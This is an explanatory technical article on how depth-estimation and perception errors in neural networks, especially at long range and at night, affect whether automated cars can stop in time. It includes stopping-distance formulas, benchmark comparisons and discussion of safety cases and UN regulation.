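# How reliable learned perception is over braking times, and what that means for automated driving safety cases

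## What must an automated car perceive before it can stop?

In automated driving, hardware and software rather than a person control a road vehicle. An automated car avoids most collisions by braking, and it can brake in time only for things that its sensors and software have already found. Much of that software now consists of neural networks, which engineers train on many examples instead of writing rules by hand. Learned perception means using such a network to estimate the car's surroundings from sensor data. Its errors matter most when it must first recognise an obstacle far ahead, and during the seconds of braking that follow.

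Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

### From image to brake

Automated cars rely mainly on three kinds of sensor. One is the camera, which records incoming light as a grid of pixels. It captures colour, lane markings and lettering in fine detail, but it doesn't record distance, so a small object close by and a large one far away can produce the same image. Depth estimation uses a neural network to estimate the distance to what each pixel shows, either from one camera (monocular) or from two mounted side by side (stereo), where an object's shift between the two images depends on how far away it is.

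Lidar measures distance directly by emitting laser pulses and timing their echoes. A pulse that returns after two thirds of a microsecond has reflected off a surface 100 m away. Radar does the same with radio waves, and the change in the echo's frequency also shows how fast an object is approaching. Radar works in the dark and in most fog, though it distinguishes neighbouring objects less sharply than a camera does.

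Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, a set of University of Waterloo slides from about 2018, divides the path from sensor to brake into sensing, perception, a model of the surroundings, planning and control, and actuation. When a pedestrian is in the road, the camera captures an image, and a network marks the pedestrian in it and estimates the distance. Tracking software links the detections from successive images into one object with a position and a speed. A planner calculates that the car's path and the pedestrian's will meet, and orders a deceleration. The brakes then need a moment to build up pressure. Each step adds to the total delay, and errors in one step affect the later ones, so the planner cannot brake for a pedestrian the network missed.

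### Who brakes when perception fails

How much depends on the chain varies with whether a person is still watching the road. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), from ISO and SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation). Engineers usually call it J3016, its SAE number. Only levels 2, 3 and 4 matter here.

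At Level 2, the system steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver supervises it and stays responsible. *Levels of Automation*, a leaflet from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes the driver's role as "You drive, you monitor". Level 2 is driver assistance, so if the network overlooks a stationary lorry, the driver is supposed to brake.

Automated driving begins at Level 3. The system performs the whole driving task, including watching for obstacles, but only under limited conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, if something fails or the car reaches the edge of its permitted conditions, the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition" without relying on a person to take over. This is a stable stop that may be in the lane or off the carriageway. Automatic emergency braking is not part of the driving automation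 levels, because it intervenes only briefly and does not change the driver's role.

A takeover request at Level 3 only helps with perception failures that the system detects. In one ISO and SAE example, a radar sensor breaks down, and the system issues a takeover request and slows the car while it waits. A network that has missed an obstacle triggers no request. Even when the network detects the obstacle, there may be no time for a handover. ISO and SAE expect a Level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, and at 100 km/h a car covers 139 m in five seconds, which is more than it needs to stop completely. From Level 3 upwards, the car's own perception therefore has to be good enough for the emergency stop.

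### Stopping distance

The stopping distance is the distance a car covers from the moment an obstacle becomes perceivable until the car stands still. It has two parts. Let *v* be the speed at the start, in metres per second, and let τ (tau) be the reaction time in seconds, which covers everything from exposing the image to building up brake pressure. During the reaction time the car keeps its speed and covers *v*τ. It then slows at a constant deceleration *a*, in metres per second squared. That takes *v*/*a* seconds, and because the speed falls evenly from *v* to zero, the average speed over the interval is *v*/2. The braking distance is therefore *v*/2 times *v*/*a*, and the total is

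*d* = *v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*),

with a total time of τ + *v*/*a*.

The table applies the formula to a car on a dry road, a car on a wet road and a loaded truck. The reaction times and decelerations are assumed round numbers, not measurements of any particular vehicle.

| Speed | Car, dry road (τ = 1 s, a = 5 m/s²) | Car, wet road (τ = 1 s, a = 3.5 m/s²) | Loaded truck, dry road (τ = 1.5 s, a = 4 m/s²) |
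| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 km/h | 33 m, 3.8 s | 41 m, 5.0 s | 45 m, 5.0 s |
| 60 km/h | 44 m, 4.3 s | 56 m, 5.8 s | 60 m, 5.7 s |
| 100 km/h | 105 m, 6.6 s | 138 m, 8.9 s | 138 m, 8.4 s |
| 130 km/h | 167 m, 8.2 s | 222 m, 11.3 s | – |

Speed affects stopping distance most, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Going from 50 to 100 km/h raises a car's braking distance on a dry road from 19 m to 77 m. Faster electronics help less, particularly at high speed. Cutting the reaction time from one second to half a second saves 7 m of the 33 m stopping distance at 50 km/h, but only 18 m of 167 m at 130 km/h.

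The grip between tyre and road limits a vehicle's deceleration to μ*g*, where μ is the coefficient of friction and *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². The table assumes firm braking at 5 m/s². Good tyres on dry asphalt allow more, and at 8 m/s² the car doing 130 km/h would stop in 118 m. But a manufacturer cannot count on those conditions everywhere. A coefficient of about 0.36, plausible for worn tyres on a wet road, limits the deceleration to 3.5 m/s² and adds 55 m to the table's stopping distance at 130 km/h. A 5% descent also reduces the deceleration by roughly 0.5 m/s².

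Mass does not appear in the formula because a heavier vehicle needs more force to slow down but also presses its tyres harder onto the road, and to a first approximation the two effects cancel. Trucks still take longer to stop than cars because their air brakes take longer to build up pressure, their tyres grip less well, and their brakes have to turn far more energy into heat. Perception that is adequate for a car may therefore be inadequate for a truck travelling at the same speed.

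Recognising an obstacle even slightly too late can greatly increase the impact speed, because a braking car loses most of its speed near the end of its stopping distance. Suppose a car at 100 km/h needs 105 m to stop but recognises the obstacle at 80 m. It travels 28 m while reacting, which leaves 52 m for braking, and it hits the obstacle at about 57 km/h.

Another common measure, time to collision, is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap closes. It is easy to confuse with the time needed to stop. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary obstacle 105 m away has a time to collision of 3.8 s but takes 6.6 s to stop. It can still stop before the obstacle because it slows down as it brakes, so it takes longer to cover the distance than it would at its initial speed.

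### Assured clear distance ahead

Traffic law in many places already contains the rule that follows from this arithmetic. Under the principle of assured clear distance ahead, drivers must go slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road they can see to be clear. Czarnecki applies the principle to automated cars as one of five basic requirements on driving behaviour, alongside vehicle stability, minimum separation, traffic regulations and the informal rules of the road. A safe speed is one at which the car's stopping distance is no longer than its perception distance. The perception distance is limited by the range of the sensors or the shape of the road, whichever limit is shorter, since a crest or a bend can hide an obstacle from any sensor.

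The rule requires positive grounds to believe that the next 105 m are clear. A network that reports no obstacle does not show this, because it may have missed an object or encountered one unlike anything in its training data. The relevant distance is therefore the reliable range, the distance up to which perception meets its stated requirement under stated conditions. This can be much shorter than the greatest distance at which a network has ever detected a pedestrian.

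The rule protects only against things that are already in the lane or that come into view at the far end of the visible stretch. A child who runs out between parked cars 15 m ahead enters the clear distance from the side, and a car that obeyed the rule may still be unable to stop. On a road one lane wide, an oncoming car shortens the clear distance as it approaches, so the visible stretch has to be long enough for both cars to stop.

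### Three meanings of "over a time horizon"

People who ask how reliable perception is "over a time horizon" may mean quite different things.

Reliable perception over braking times may mean seeing an obstacle early enough to stop. This is a requirement on distance, since the car must recognise the obstacle while it is still at least one stopping distance away. At 130 km/h on a wet road, that is 222 m. Dividing the distance by the car's speed expresses the requirement in seconds.

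Reliability over braking times may mean that the network keeps detecting an obstacle while the car brakes. A stop from 100 km/h lasts 6.6 s, and a camera that takes 30 images a second delivers about 200 in that time. Tracking software can bridge a gap of a few images, but if the obstacle disappears from the network's output for a full second, the planner may release the brake. Near the start of the stop, the car travels up to 28 m in that second. Successive images show nearly the same scene, so a network that misses an obstacle in one image is likely to miss it in the next.

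Even flawless perception of the present is not enough to predict where other road users will be when an automated car arrives. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 6 m in the 4.3 s that a car needs to stop from 60 km/h, enough to get from the pavement to the middle of the road. A cyclist at 5 m/s covers 22 m in the same time. Scene prediction estimates such changes, and its prediction horizon is how many seconds ahead it reaches. Some prediction systems use a world model, a network trained to predict future observations or states of the scene.

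Good results on one of these tasks are weak evidence of good results on the others. A network may place a distant car accurately in a single image but lose track of it every few seconds, and a model that forecasts traffic well three seconds ahead may never have been tested on a dark object at 150 m. Written requirements can blur these distinctions too. Czarnecki's sample requirement for pedestrian detection specifies a range of 10 m, a delay of at most 0.5 s, a position error within 0.5 m, and a probability of at most one in a billion of missing the pedestrian. With that delay and braking at 5 m/s², a car can stop within 10 m from about 28 km/h. The sample does not specify whether the probability applies to each image, each second or each encounter with a pedestrian, and these would be very different requirements for a stop that lasts several seconds.

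### The operational design domain and the safety case

No perception system works equally well everywhere, so manufacturers restrict where and when their cars may drive themselves. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) quotes the J3016 definition, which names environment, geography, time of day, traffic and road features. An ODD might be "motorways with separate carriageways, by day, without snow, up to 100 km/h". These conditions affect stopping: the speed limit caps the speed *v*, the weather bounds the deceleration *a*, and daylight affects how far the cameras can be trusted. At dusk, a car on such a motorway leaves this ODD, and the system has to hand over control or stop the car.

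An ODD is always a coarse description. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch point out that nobody can specify an open road environment down to the pixels that a network receives. Two scenes that both count as "motorway, by day" can produce very different camera images, for example if a low sun shines into the lens in one of them.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. For a small urban shuttle, the claim might be that on lit streets, at up to 50 km/h, it stops before it reaches any pedestrian standing in its lane. The argument would be that the shuttle needs 33 m to stop, recognises pedestrians at 45 m or more, and keeps track of them until it has stopped. Brake tests, recorded drives and test-track trials with dummies would supply the evidence. The claim fails if the recognition distance holds only for pedestrians in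 light clothing, even if the brakes perform as stated.

Safety cases are about to become a legal requirement in many countries. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a first global regulation for automated driving systems, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as its core. The rules cover Level 3 and above. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but that the rules prescribe no fixed test procedures. The binding version is not yet in force. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the member states of the underlying agreement that the regulation will count as adopted after six months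 unless more than one-fifth of them object. The United States and China take part through a parallel agreement, under which each country decides whether to write the rules into its own law.

### Two measures of depth error

Researchers who test depth estimation mostly report two figures. AbsRel, the mean absolute relative error, takes the error at each pixel as a fraction of the true depth and averages over all *N* pixels:

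AbsRel = (1/*N*) Σ |*estimated depth* − *true depth*| / *true depth*.

A lower AbsRel is better. The other figure, δ1 (delta one), is the share of pixels whose estimated depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, and higher is better. Suppose three pixels show surfaces at 10, 50 and 100 m, and a network estimates 11, 45 and 130 m. The relative errors are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30, so AbsRel, their mean, is about 0.17. Only the first two estimates are within a factor of 1.25, so δ1 is 67%.

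Neither figure translates directly into safety. Both omit the sign of the error, so they don't distinguish underestimating a distance, which makes a car brake needlessly, from overestimating it, which makes the car brake too late. Both also weight every pixel equally, although a pedestrian at 100 m fills about a hundredth as many pixels as at 10 m. Abrecht and colleagues point out that standard training methods likewise count every example equally, whereas in a safety analysis some errors are much more severe than others. Finally, both figures describe only the test images, which are at best a sample of the roads where the car will drive.

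Errors that look small on these scales can be serious on the road. Suppose again that a car travelling at 100 km/h needs 105 m to stop, and that it begins to stop when the estimated distance to an obstacle falls to 105 m. If the network overestimates the distance by 10%, the true distance is only 95 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h unless it brakes harder than planned. With an overestimate of 25%, the limit δ1 allows, it hits at 52 km/h.

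## Why does learned depth fail for distant objects?

Depth errors of 10 to 25% are common for objects more than 100 m away. These errors come partly from the geometry of cameras, which training cannot change, and partly from the data engineers use to train and test the networks.

### Few pixels

A camera projects an object of height *H* at distance *z* onto *fH*/*z* pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. With *f* = 2,000 pixels, a 1.7 m pedestrian is 340 pixels tall at 10 m, 68 at 50 m and 23 at 150 m. The pixel height also changes more slowly as distance grows, so a one-pixel difference corresponds to about 0.7 m at 50 m and almost 7 m at 150 m. Even a perfect measurement of the pixel height does not determine the distance, because a 1.5 m person at 132 m is also 23 pixels tall. *Vision-based ACC with a single camera* (Stein, Mano and Shashua) works out how this geometry limits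 the accuracy of distance and closing speed estimates in adaptive cruise control.

Many networks never receive all of those pixels. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin et al., 2026) reports that limits on computing power forced camera-based models to use 8-megapixel images shrunk by a factor of three. Shrinking each side that much leaves the pedestrian at 150 m with about 8 pixels, and a piece of lost cargo with one or two.

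Another cue is position in the image, since on a flat road the base of a nearby object appears lower than the base of a distant one. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that van Dijk and de Croon showed in 2019 that one depth network relied mainly on this vertical position and much less on apparent size. The cue weakens quickly with distance. From a camera 1.5 m above the road, a pedestrian's feet appear 60 pixels below the horizon at 50 m, but only 20 pixels below it at 150 m. If the car's nose pitches by 0.1°, the image shifts by 3.5 pixels. A method that assumes a fixed horizon can then estimate 50 m as 53 m, and 150 m as 182 m. Cars pitch like this constantly. In *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues found that ten position measurements a second were too few to capture the pitching and rolling of their test car,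 and used 50 a second to correct their lidar data.

### Training labels thin out with distance

Engineers usually train a depth network by adjusting it to reduce the difference between its estimates and lidar measurements of the same scene. Only pixels with a lidar measurement count towards that difference. Lidar pulses spread apart as they travel, so the number that hit an object falls with the square of its distance. One lidar on Schwarzkopf and colleagues' car spaces its measurements 0.18° apart horizontally and 0.24° vertically, so a pedestrian half a metre wide receives about 160 points at 20 m and about three at 150 m. Dark surfaces also reduce the lidar's range, from a maximum of 500 m to 250 m for a surface that reflects 10% of the light.

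The vast majority of training examples are therefore nearby, and the usual way of scoring errors can add to the imbalance. In *Sparse-LiDAR Prompting of Monocular Geometry Foundations*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) say it is conventional to weight each error by 1/*z*, where *z* is the distance. A one-metre error at 150 m then counts a tenth as much as the same error at 15 m.

Public driving datasets also rarely contain 3D labels beyond 80 m, according to Ghilotti and colleagues. If a network's training labels end there, a lorry at 150 m has no label, and training does not penalise the network for placing it at 70 m. Its estimates can then stop rising with the true distance, an effect known as range saturation. *Extrapolation Matters* (2026) describes depth beyond lidar coverage as extrapolation and argues that researchers pay too little attention to it.

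Testing often has the same limit. Zheng and colleagues note that evaluation on KITTI, a widely used German driving dataset, is normally capped at 80 m, and that almost no results are broken down by distance between 50 and 150 m. Schwarzkopf and colleagues also found that depth benchmarks rarely go beyond 80 to 100 m. With the reaction times and decelerations assumed earlier, a car can stop within 80 m from about 85 km/h on a dry road and 74 km/h on a wet one. A good KITTI score is therefore no evidence that a car can stop in time from motorway speed. The gap is wider for trucks, because a fully loaded truck travelling at 120 km/h needs 150 to 200 m or more to stop, according to Ghilotti and colleagues.

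### Scale from a single image

A single image does not determine the scale of a scene. An object photographed from nearby with a short focal length can look the same as one photographed from far away with a long focal length. Supplying the focal length removes that ambiguity, but estimating depth still depends on how large things are, which the network learns from regularities in its training data, such as the usual width of a lane, the size of cars and the height of the camera above the road. Jiang, Luo and colleagues note that a scale learned from one camera and one kind of scene usually does not transfer to other datasets.

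One study tested 11 recent models on 4,406 images from seven datasets, two of them driving datasets, and counted an image as a failure if its δ1 was below 50%. The best model failed on 7.7% of images, averaged over the datasets. In 78.8% of failures, the shapes and relative distances were right and only the overall scale was wrong. But the failures clustered in two non-driving datasets, and one model failed on only 0.3% of KITTI images. The analysis did not separate near from far pixels, so it explains how scale errors arise but not how fast they grow with distance.

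The transfer problem also occurs in road scenes. *FoundationGeo* (2026) reports that MoGe-2, a widely used model, had an AbsRel of 0.18 and a δ1 of only 63% on KITTI.

More varied training data may reduce the problem. *MetricAnything* (2026) reports that accuracy improved steadily as training data grew to about 20 million images with depth measurements, taken with more than 10,000 camera models. But Jiang, Luo and colleagues tested 11 models, including two MetricAnything models, and none came close to eliminating failures. They also found that larger versions of a model usually reduced errors in scale but did not eliminate them.

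### Stereo error grows with the square of distance

Two cameras avoid the scale problem because the distance between them, the baseline *B*, is a known length. For an object at distance *z*, the shift between the two images, called the disparity *d*, is *fB*/*z* pixels, so *z* = *fB*/*d*. Differentiating shows how a small disparity error δ*d* changes the distance:

δ*z* ≈ *z*²δ*d*/(*fB*).

*Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (Huang, 2026) gives *f* = 2,000 pixels and *B* = 0.3 m as typical for a truck's stereo camera, so *fB* is 600. If the matching software errs by a quarter of a pixel, the distance error at 50 m, where the disparity is 12 pixels, is 2,500 × 0.25/600, or about 1 m. At 150 m, the disparity is 4 pixels and the error is about 9 m. Tripling the distance multiplies the error in metres by nine and the relative error by three, from 2% to 6%.

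*Fisheye Stereo Vision* (Jiang, Holzel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same formula covers different kinds of error. Averaging over many pixels or images reduces δ*d* if it is random scatter between measurements, but not if it comes from a slight misalignment of the cameras, because every measurement then shares the same error. Ghilotti and colleagues checked their cameras to a tolerance of 0.015°. In the example camera, a misalignment of that size shifts the disparity by half a pixel, so an object at 150 m appears at 133 m or 172 m, depending on the direction of the misalignment.

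A longer baseline or a finer image reduces the error, but the error still grows with the square of distance. In an experiment in *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* (2026), using four times as many pixels halved the depth uncertainty. A longer baseline also leaves more of the scene visible to only one camera, which makes triangulation impossible there, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026).

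### The KITScenes benchmark

Schwarzkopf and colleagues published the KITScenes dataset in June 2026. They drove through Karlsruhe, Frankfurt and Sindelfingen with seven lidars, which together reach more than 400 m. That range let them check depth estimates at distances most earlier datasets do not cover.

The reference depth combines lidar measurements from one second before to one second after each image, projected into the camera's view with outliers removed. The images are ten seconds apart. The single-camera models received pictures from a 16-megapixel camera, and the stereo models received pairs from two 7-megapixel cameras. The table shows AbsRel followed by δ1.

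| Model | Input | 0–100 m | 100–200 m | Beyond 200 m | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MapAnything | one camera | 0.153, 81% | 0.516, 11% | 0.778, 0% | 0.160, 80% |
| Depth Anything 3 | one camera | 0.273, 51% | 0.481, 11% | 0.708, 1% | 0.277, 50% |
| UniDAC | one camera | 0.393, 23% | 0.327, 35% | 0.567, 1% | 0.392, 24% |
| FoundationStereo | stereo | 0.131, 96% | 0.166, 83% | 0.179, 76% | 0.132, 96% |

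Among the single-camera models, the ranking by AbsRel reverses completely at 100 m. MapAnything is by far the best at close range and the worst beyond 100 m, while UniDAC goes from last to first. The overall score doesn't show this because nearly all the measured pixels are close. Pixels beyond 100 m carry only about 2% of the weight, as estimated from the table. An engineer who used the overall score to choose a model for motorway driving would therefore pick the one that performs worst at motorway stopping distances. UniDAC is hardly a good choice either, since two thirds of its estimates between 100 and 200 m are off by more than a factor of 1.25.

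The single-camera models systematically underestimate large distances. Their estimates start to fall below the lidar measurements at 75 to 125 m, depending on the model. Between 100 and 200 m, the average error is 44 m for UniDAC, 65 m for Depth Anything 3 and 70 m for MapAnything.

These averages can be used to roughly reconstruct the saturation. Dividing the mean error in metres by the mean relative error gives a typical true distance of about 135 m for the middle range and 260 m for the far one. If nearly all the errors are underestimates, the corresponding estimates at those two distances are about 65 and 58 m for MapAnything, 70 and 77 m for Depth Anything 3, and 91 and 114 m for UniDAC. The first two models' estimates hardly change even though the true distance almost doubles.

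FoundationStereo degrades much less. Its average disparity error falls from 2.2 pixels at close range to 1.2 pixels beyond 200 m, but its relative depth error rises, which is consistent with the stereo formula.

Schwarzkopf and colleagues tested all these models without training them on KITScenes. A manufacturer trains its network on its own cameras and roads, and often combines it with other sensors, so a production system should do better. The benchmark measures how well a general-purpose model performs with an unfamiliar camera and at distances that its training hardly covered. The scores also cover all kinds of pixels, including buildings and trees. The dataset does not yet mark individual vehicles and pedestrians, so the errors on the objects a car must brake for could be larger or smaller.

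### Models trained on long-range data

TruckDrive helps separate the effect of training from that of geometry. Ghilotti and colleagues, at Princeton University and the truck automation company Torc Robotics, recorded mostly motorway driving in eight US states, with lidars that reach 400 m. They trained existing models on about 140,000 labelled samples and tested them on 25,000 others. The table shows the mean depth error in metres.

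| Model | Input | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m | 250–1,000 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniDepthV2 | one camera | 2.7 | 10.6 | 28.4 | 103 |
| MapAnything | five overlapping cameras | 5.1 | 16.7 | 39.2 | 121 |
| BridgeDepth | stereo, 1.57 m baseline | 2.5 | 8.3 | 20.2 | 69 |

Training on distant objects seems to help a lot. MapAnything's error was 17 m at 50 to 150 m and 39 m at 150 to 250 m, compared with 70 m at 100 to 200 m on KITScenes, although the roads, cameras and distance ranges differ. UniDepthV2's error was about 11% at 100 m and 14% at 200 m, using the middle of each range as the distance. That is far from saturation, but an error of this size turned a planned stop from 100 km/h into a 35 km/h collision in the earlier example.

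The stereo error is larger than geometry alone would explain. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a baseline of 1.57 m and a quarter-pixel error, the formula gives a depth error of about 3 m at 200 m, whereas BridgeDepth's mean error at 150 to 250 m is 20 m. Ghilotti and colleagues attribute the steep rise in error with distance to the use of downsized images, in which the disparities of distant objects almost vanish. More computing power in the car could allow larger images and recover some of the lost accuracy.

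Their object detection results suggest that judging distance is harder for cameras than recognising objects. Detection researchers score models by mean average precision, a score out of 100% that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. The best model that only had to mark objects in the image scored 64% up to 50 m and 43% at 150 to 250 m. A camera-based model that had to locate objects in three dimensions fell from 36% to 0.3%. The two tasks used different networks, so the comparison is loose, but a score of 0.3% means the model placed almost no distant objects correctly. A lidar-based model fell only from 30% to 22%.

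Schwarzkopf and colleagues noted that no TruckDrive data were public when they wrote, so outside researchers may not yet have been able to check these figures. Torc also builds the kind of truck that the dataset shows a need for.

Zheng and colleagues tested a cheaper remedy, modifying MoGe-2 to accept a few lidar points (0.5% of the pixels) and fine-tuning it. Between 100 and 150 m, AbsRel fell from 0.27 to 0.13 on one set of simulated road scenes and from 0.19 to 0.12 on another. Some of the gain may come from the fine-tuning rather than the lidar points. The scenes contained no real weather or sensor faults, and the researchers work for a lidar manufacturer.

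### What this does to time to collision

If the planner uses distance alone, underestimating the distance to an obstacle is harmless because the car should brake too early. But many braking functions also use time to collision, which requires the closing speed. A system that doesn't measure this speed directly can calculate it from the change between successive distance estimates, in which case errors in those estimates affect both distance and speed.

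If the network gets every distance wrong by the same factor *c*, its estimate of a true distance *z* is *ẑ* = *cz*. The closing speed calculated from these estimates is wrong by the same factor. Time to collision is distance divided by closing speed, so *c* cancels and the result is correct even if every estimated distance is 30% too short.

Saturation behaves differently, because it compresses large distances more than small ones. A simple model of it is

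*ẑ* = *c*·*z*^β, with β below 1.

If the true gap closes at speed *v*, the estimated gap closes at *cβz*^(β−1)·*v*. Dividing the estimated distance by the estimated closing speed gives

*ẑ*/(*cβz*^(β−1)·*v*) = *z*/(β*v*) = TTC/β,

where TTC is the true time to collision. The constant *c* has dropped out again, but β remains. With β = 0.7, a true 5 s becomes 7.1 s.

A car travelling at 100 km/h would reach a stationary lorry 139 m ahead in 5 s. If β is 0.7 and *c* is set so that the estimate is correct at 50 m, the network places the lorry at 102 m, which is 37 m too close, and the gap appears to close at only 52 km/h. To the planner, the stationary lorry therefore appears to be driving ahead at 48 km/h, and avoiding it seems to require a deceleration of 1.0 m/s². The car actually needs 2.8 m/s², even if it starts braking immediately.

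The choice of braking rule therefore determines whether the error makes the car brake too early or too late. This car needs 105 m to stop. If it brakes when the estimated distance falls to 105 m, the true distance is 144 m, so it brakes much earlier than necessary. If it brakes when the calculated time to collision falls to 3.8 s, the time it takes to cover 105 m at this speed, the lorry is only 73 m away, and the car hits it at about 64 km/h.

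The assumed β of 0.7 is not extreme for a model that has not been trained on distant objects. The distances reconstructed from KITScenes imply a β of about 0.3 for UniDAC between 135 and 260 m and about 0.1 for Depth Anything 3. MapAnything's estimates do not rise with true distance at all, so an approaching obstacle would seem to stand still relative to the car. These values come from comparing different surfaces in different images. Measuring β directly would require following a single object as the car approaches, which the benchmark cannot do with one image every ten seconds. TruckDrive reports the size of its depth errors but not their direction, so its results do not show whether training on distant objects removes the compression.

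A manufacturer that knew the exact compression could correct for it, as long as the estimates still increased with distance. But the correction would have to hold in every scene, and Jiang, Luo and colleagues found that scale errors vary with image content. They compared pictures of the same table with and without objects on it, and adding the objects reduced the average scale error of 10 of the 11 models. If something similar happens on a road, the scale could drift as the view changes during an approach. Even without compression, if the estimated distance grew by 5% a second relative to the true distance, a time to collision of 5 s would be estimated as 6.7 s.

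Random errors in distance also make estimates of closing speed unreliable. If the example stereo camera makes independent errors of 9 m in two measurements half a second apart, the calculated closing speed is typically wrong by about 26 m/s, almost the speed of the car. Tracking software has to average over many images to get a usable value, which takes time.

The TTC/β result does not apply when the closing speed comes from another source. Radar measures closing speed directly, as do the lidars on the TruckDrive vehicle. Combining the network's distance estimate of 102 m with the true closing speed gives 3.7 s instead of 5 s, so the error makes the car brake early.

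A camera can also obtain time to collision without estimating depth. As an object approaches, its image grows, and dividing the image's size by its rate of growth gives the time remaining at constant speed. *Forward collision warning with a single camera* (Dagan, Mano and colleagues) describes a warning system that takes this approach, using the size and position of vehicles in the image. Compression of the depth scale cannot affect this method, but the shortage of pixels can. For a car travelling at 100 km/h, the image of a pedestrian 139 m away grows from 24.5 to 27.2 pixels in half a second. Missing one pixel of that growth raises the estimated time to collision from 5 s to 7.6 s.

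## What does low light do to learned perception?

By day, the sun lights a pedestrian 150 m away as strongly as one 20 m away. On an unlit road at night, most of the light comes from the car's headlights, which weaken with distance, so the objects that cover the fewest pixels are also the darkest.

### Photons, noise and blur

During each exposure, a camera pixel counts the photons that reach it. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects *N* of them on average is typically off by about √*N* in any one image. The electronics add a further error, the read noise σ, which doesn't depend on the light. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

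*N*/√(*N* + σ²).

Turning up the camera's gain makes a dark image look brighter, but it amplifies the noise along with the signal.

A headlight beam spreads out as it travels, so its illumination falls with the square of distance. Suppose that on high beam a dark trouser leg 30 m away sends 400 photons to a pixel, the hedge just behind it sends 600, and the read noise is 5. The difference of 200 photons is about six times the noise in that difference. At 100 m the counts are 36 and 54, and the difference of 18 is only one and a half times the noise. The leg also covers a ninth to a twelfth as many pixels. A network can average over neighbouring pixels to recover an outline, but fine texture disappears.

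Clothing has a large effect on how bright a person looks. A coat that reflects 5% of the light returns a tenth as much as one that reflects 50%, so its wearer has to be about three times closer to look equally bright.

A longer exposure collects more light but also increases motion blur. A camera that takes 30 images a second can expose each one for at most 33 ms. If the car is turning at 10° a second, a 33 ms exposure with a focal length of 2,000 pixels smears the image sideways by 12 pixels, and a pedestrian 50 m away is only about 20 pixels wide. A 5 ms exposure reduces the smear to 2 pixels but collects less than a sixth as much light.

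### How far the headlamps reach

Low beams point slightly downwards to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers. If a lamp sits 0.7 m above the road and the upper edge of its beam drops by 1 cm per metre, that edge meets the road at 70 m. With the reaction times and decelerations assumed earlier, a car can stop within 70 m from 79 km/h on a dry road and 68 km/h on a wet one. But the beam lights only the lowest 20 cm of a pedestrian 50 m away. Real low beams leak some light above the edge and usually reach further on the kerb side, so this geometry gives only a rough estimate of their range.

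High beams have no such edge, but a car can't use them freely in traffic. Headlamps on oncoming cars saturate some of the camera's pixels, and light scattering inside the lens brightens others, which can hide a pedestrian standing beside an oncoming car.

### Why networks trained by day do worse at night

Depth networks rely on cues such as the point where an object meets the road. If the road and the object's lower edge are equally black, the network has to infer the distance from whatever is visible nearby. *DASP* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows an example from Oxford in which two earlier night-time methods fail to capture a tree in a dark part of the image.

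Noise also disturbs the patterns a network has learned to detect. *OpenDepth* (Zhang, Li and Yang, 2026) compared a depth network's internal signals for clean images and for degraded versions of them. In one network built on an image generator, the signals already differed greatly in the first layers, so the later layers received signals unlike their daytime input.

They also tested models on KITTI and an artificially darkened version of it. For Depth Anything V2, a widely used model, darkening raised AbsRel from 0.083 to 0.130 and lowered δ1 from 93% to 83%. Both sets come from the same daytime drives, so different roads can't explain the drop in accuracy. But artificial darkening doesn't reproduce headlamps or glare, so accuracy may be lower still on real nights.

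Self-supervised training has an additional problem. It needs no lidar, because the network learns from video alone. One network estimates the depth of each pixel, and another estimates how the camera moved between two images. Software uses both estimates to reconstruct one image, *I*, from the other, and training reduces the difference between *I* and the reconstruction *Î*. Huang and colleagues use a standard form of this error:

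*L* = 0.85 · (1 − SSIM(*I*, *Î*))/2 + 0.15 · |*I* − *Î*|,

where SSIM is a score for how similar the two images are in local brightness, contrast and structure.

The method assumes that a surface looks equally bright in both images. Headlamps break that assumption because they move with the car. At 50 km/h, a patch of road 20 m ahead becomes about 15% brighter in a tenth of a second. The correct depth then still leaves an error, and a wrong depth may leave a smaller one. The pool of light also stays in the same place in the image while the car moves, as a very distant surface would.

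Huang and colleagues retrained Monodepth2, a self-supervised depth network designed for daylight, on night images. Its average error (AbsRel) was 58% of the true distance on night drives in Oxford and 119% on night drives in Boston and Singapore.

### The ROVR dataset

Networks that learn from lidar avoid this problem because lidar emits its own light. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a compact unit with a single lidar and a forward-facing camera that costs roughly a hundredth as much as a research vehicle's sensors. The team used it to record about 200,000 images in North America, Europe and Asia. Software labelled each image by road type and as normal, night or rain. The training set has 21,873 night images, 11% of the total, and the test set has 1,190.

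The table shows AbsRel followed by δ1. The first three models learned from ROVR's own training images. UniDepth v2 did not.

| Model | Normal | Night | Rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VA-DepthNet | 0.18, 89% | 0.17, 88% | 0.17, 87% |
| DCDepth | 0.20, 88% | 0.18, 87% | 0.18, 86% |
| IEBins | 0.21, 85% | 0.21, 85% | 0.29, 70% |
| UniDepth v2 | 1.76, 65% | 0.68, 64% | 0.98, 60% |

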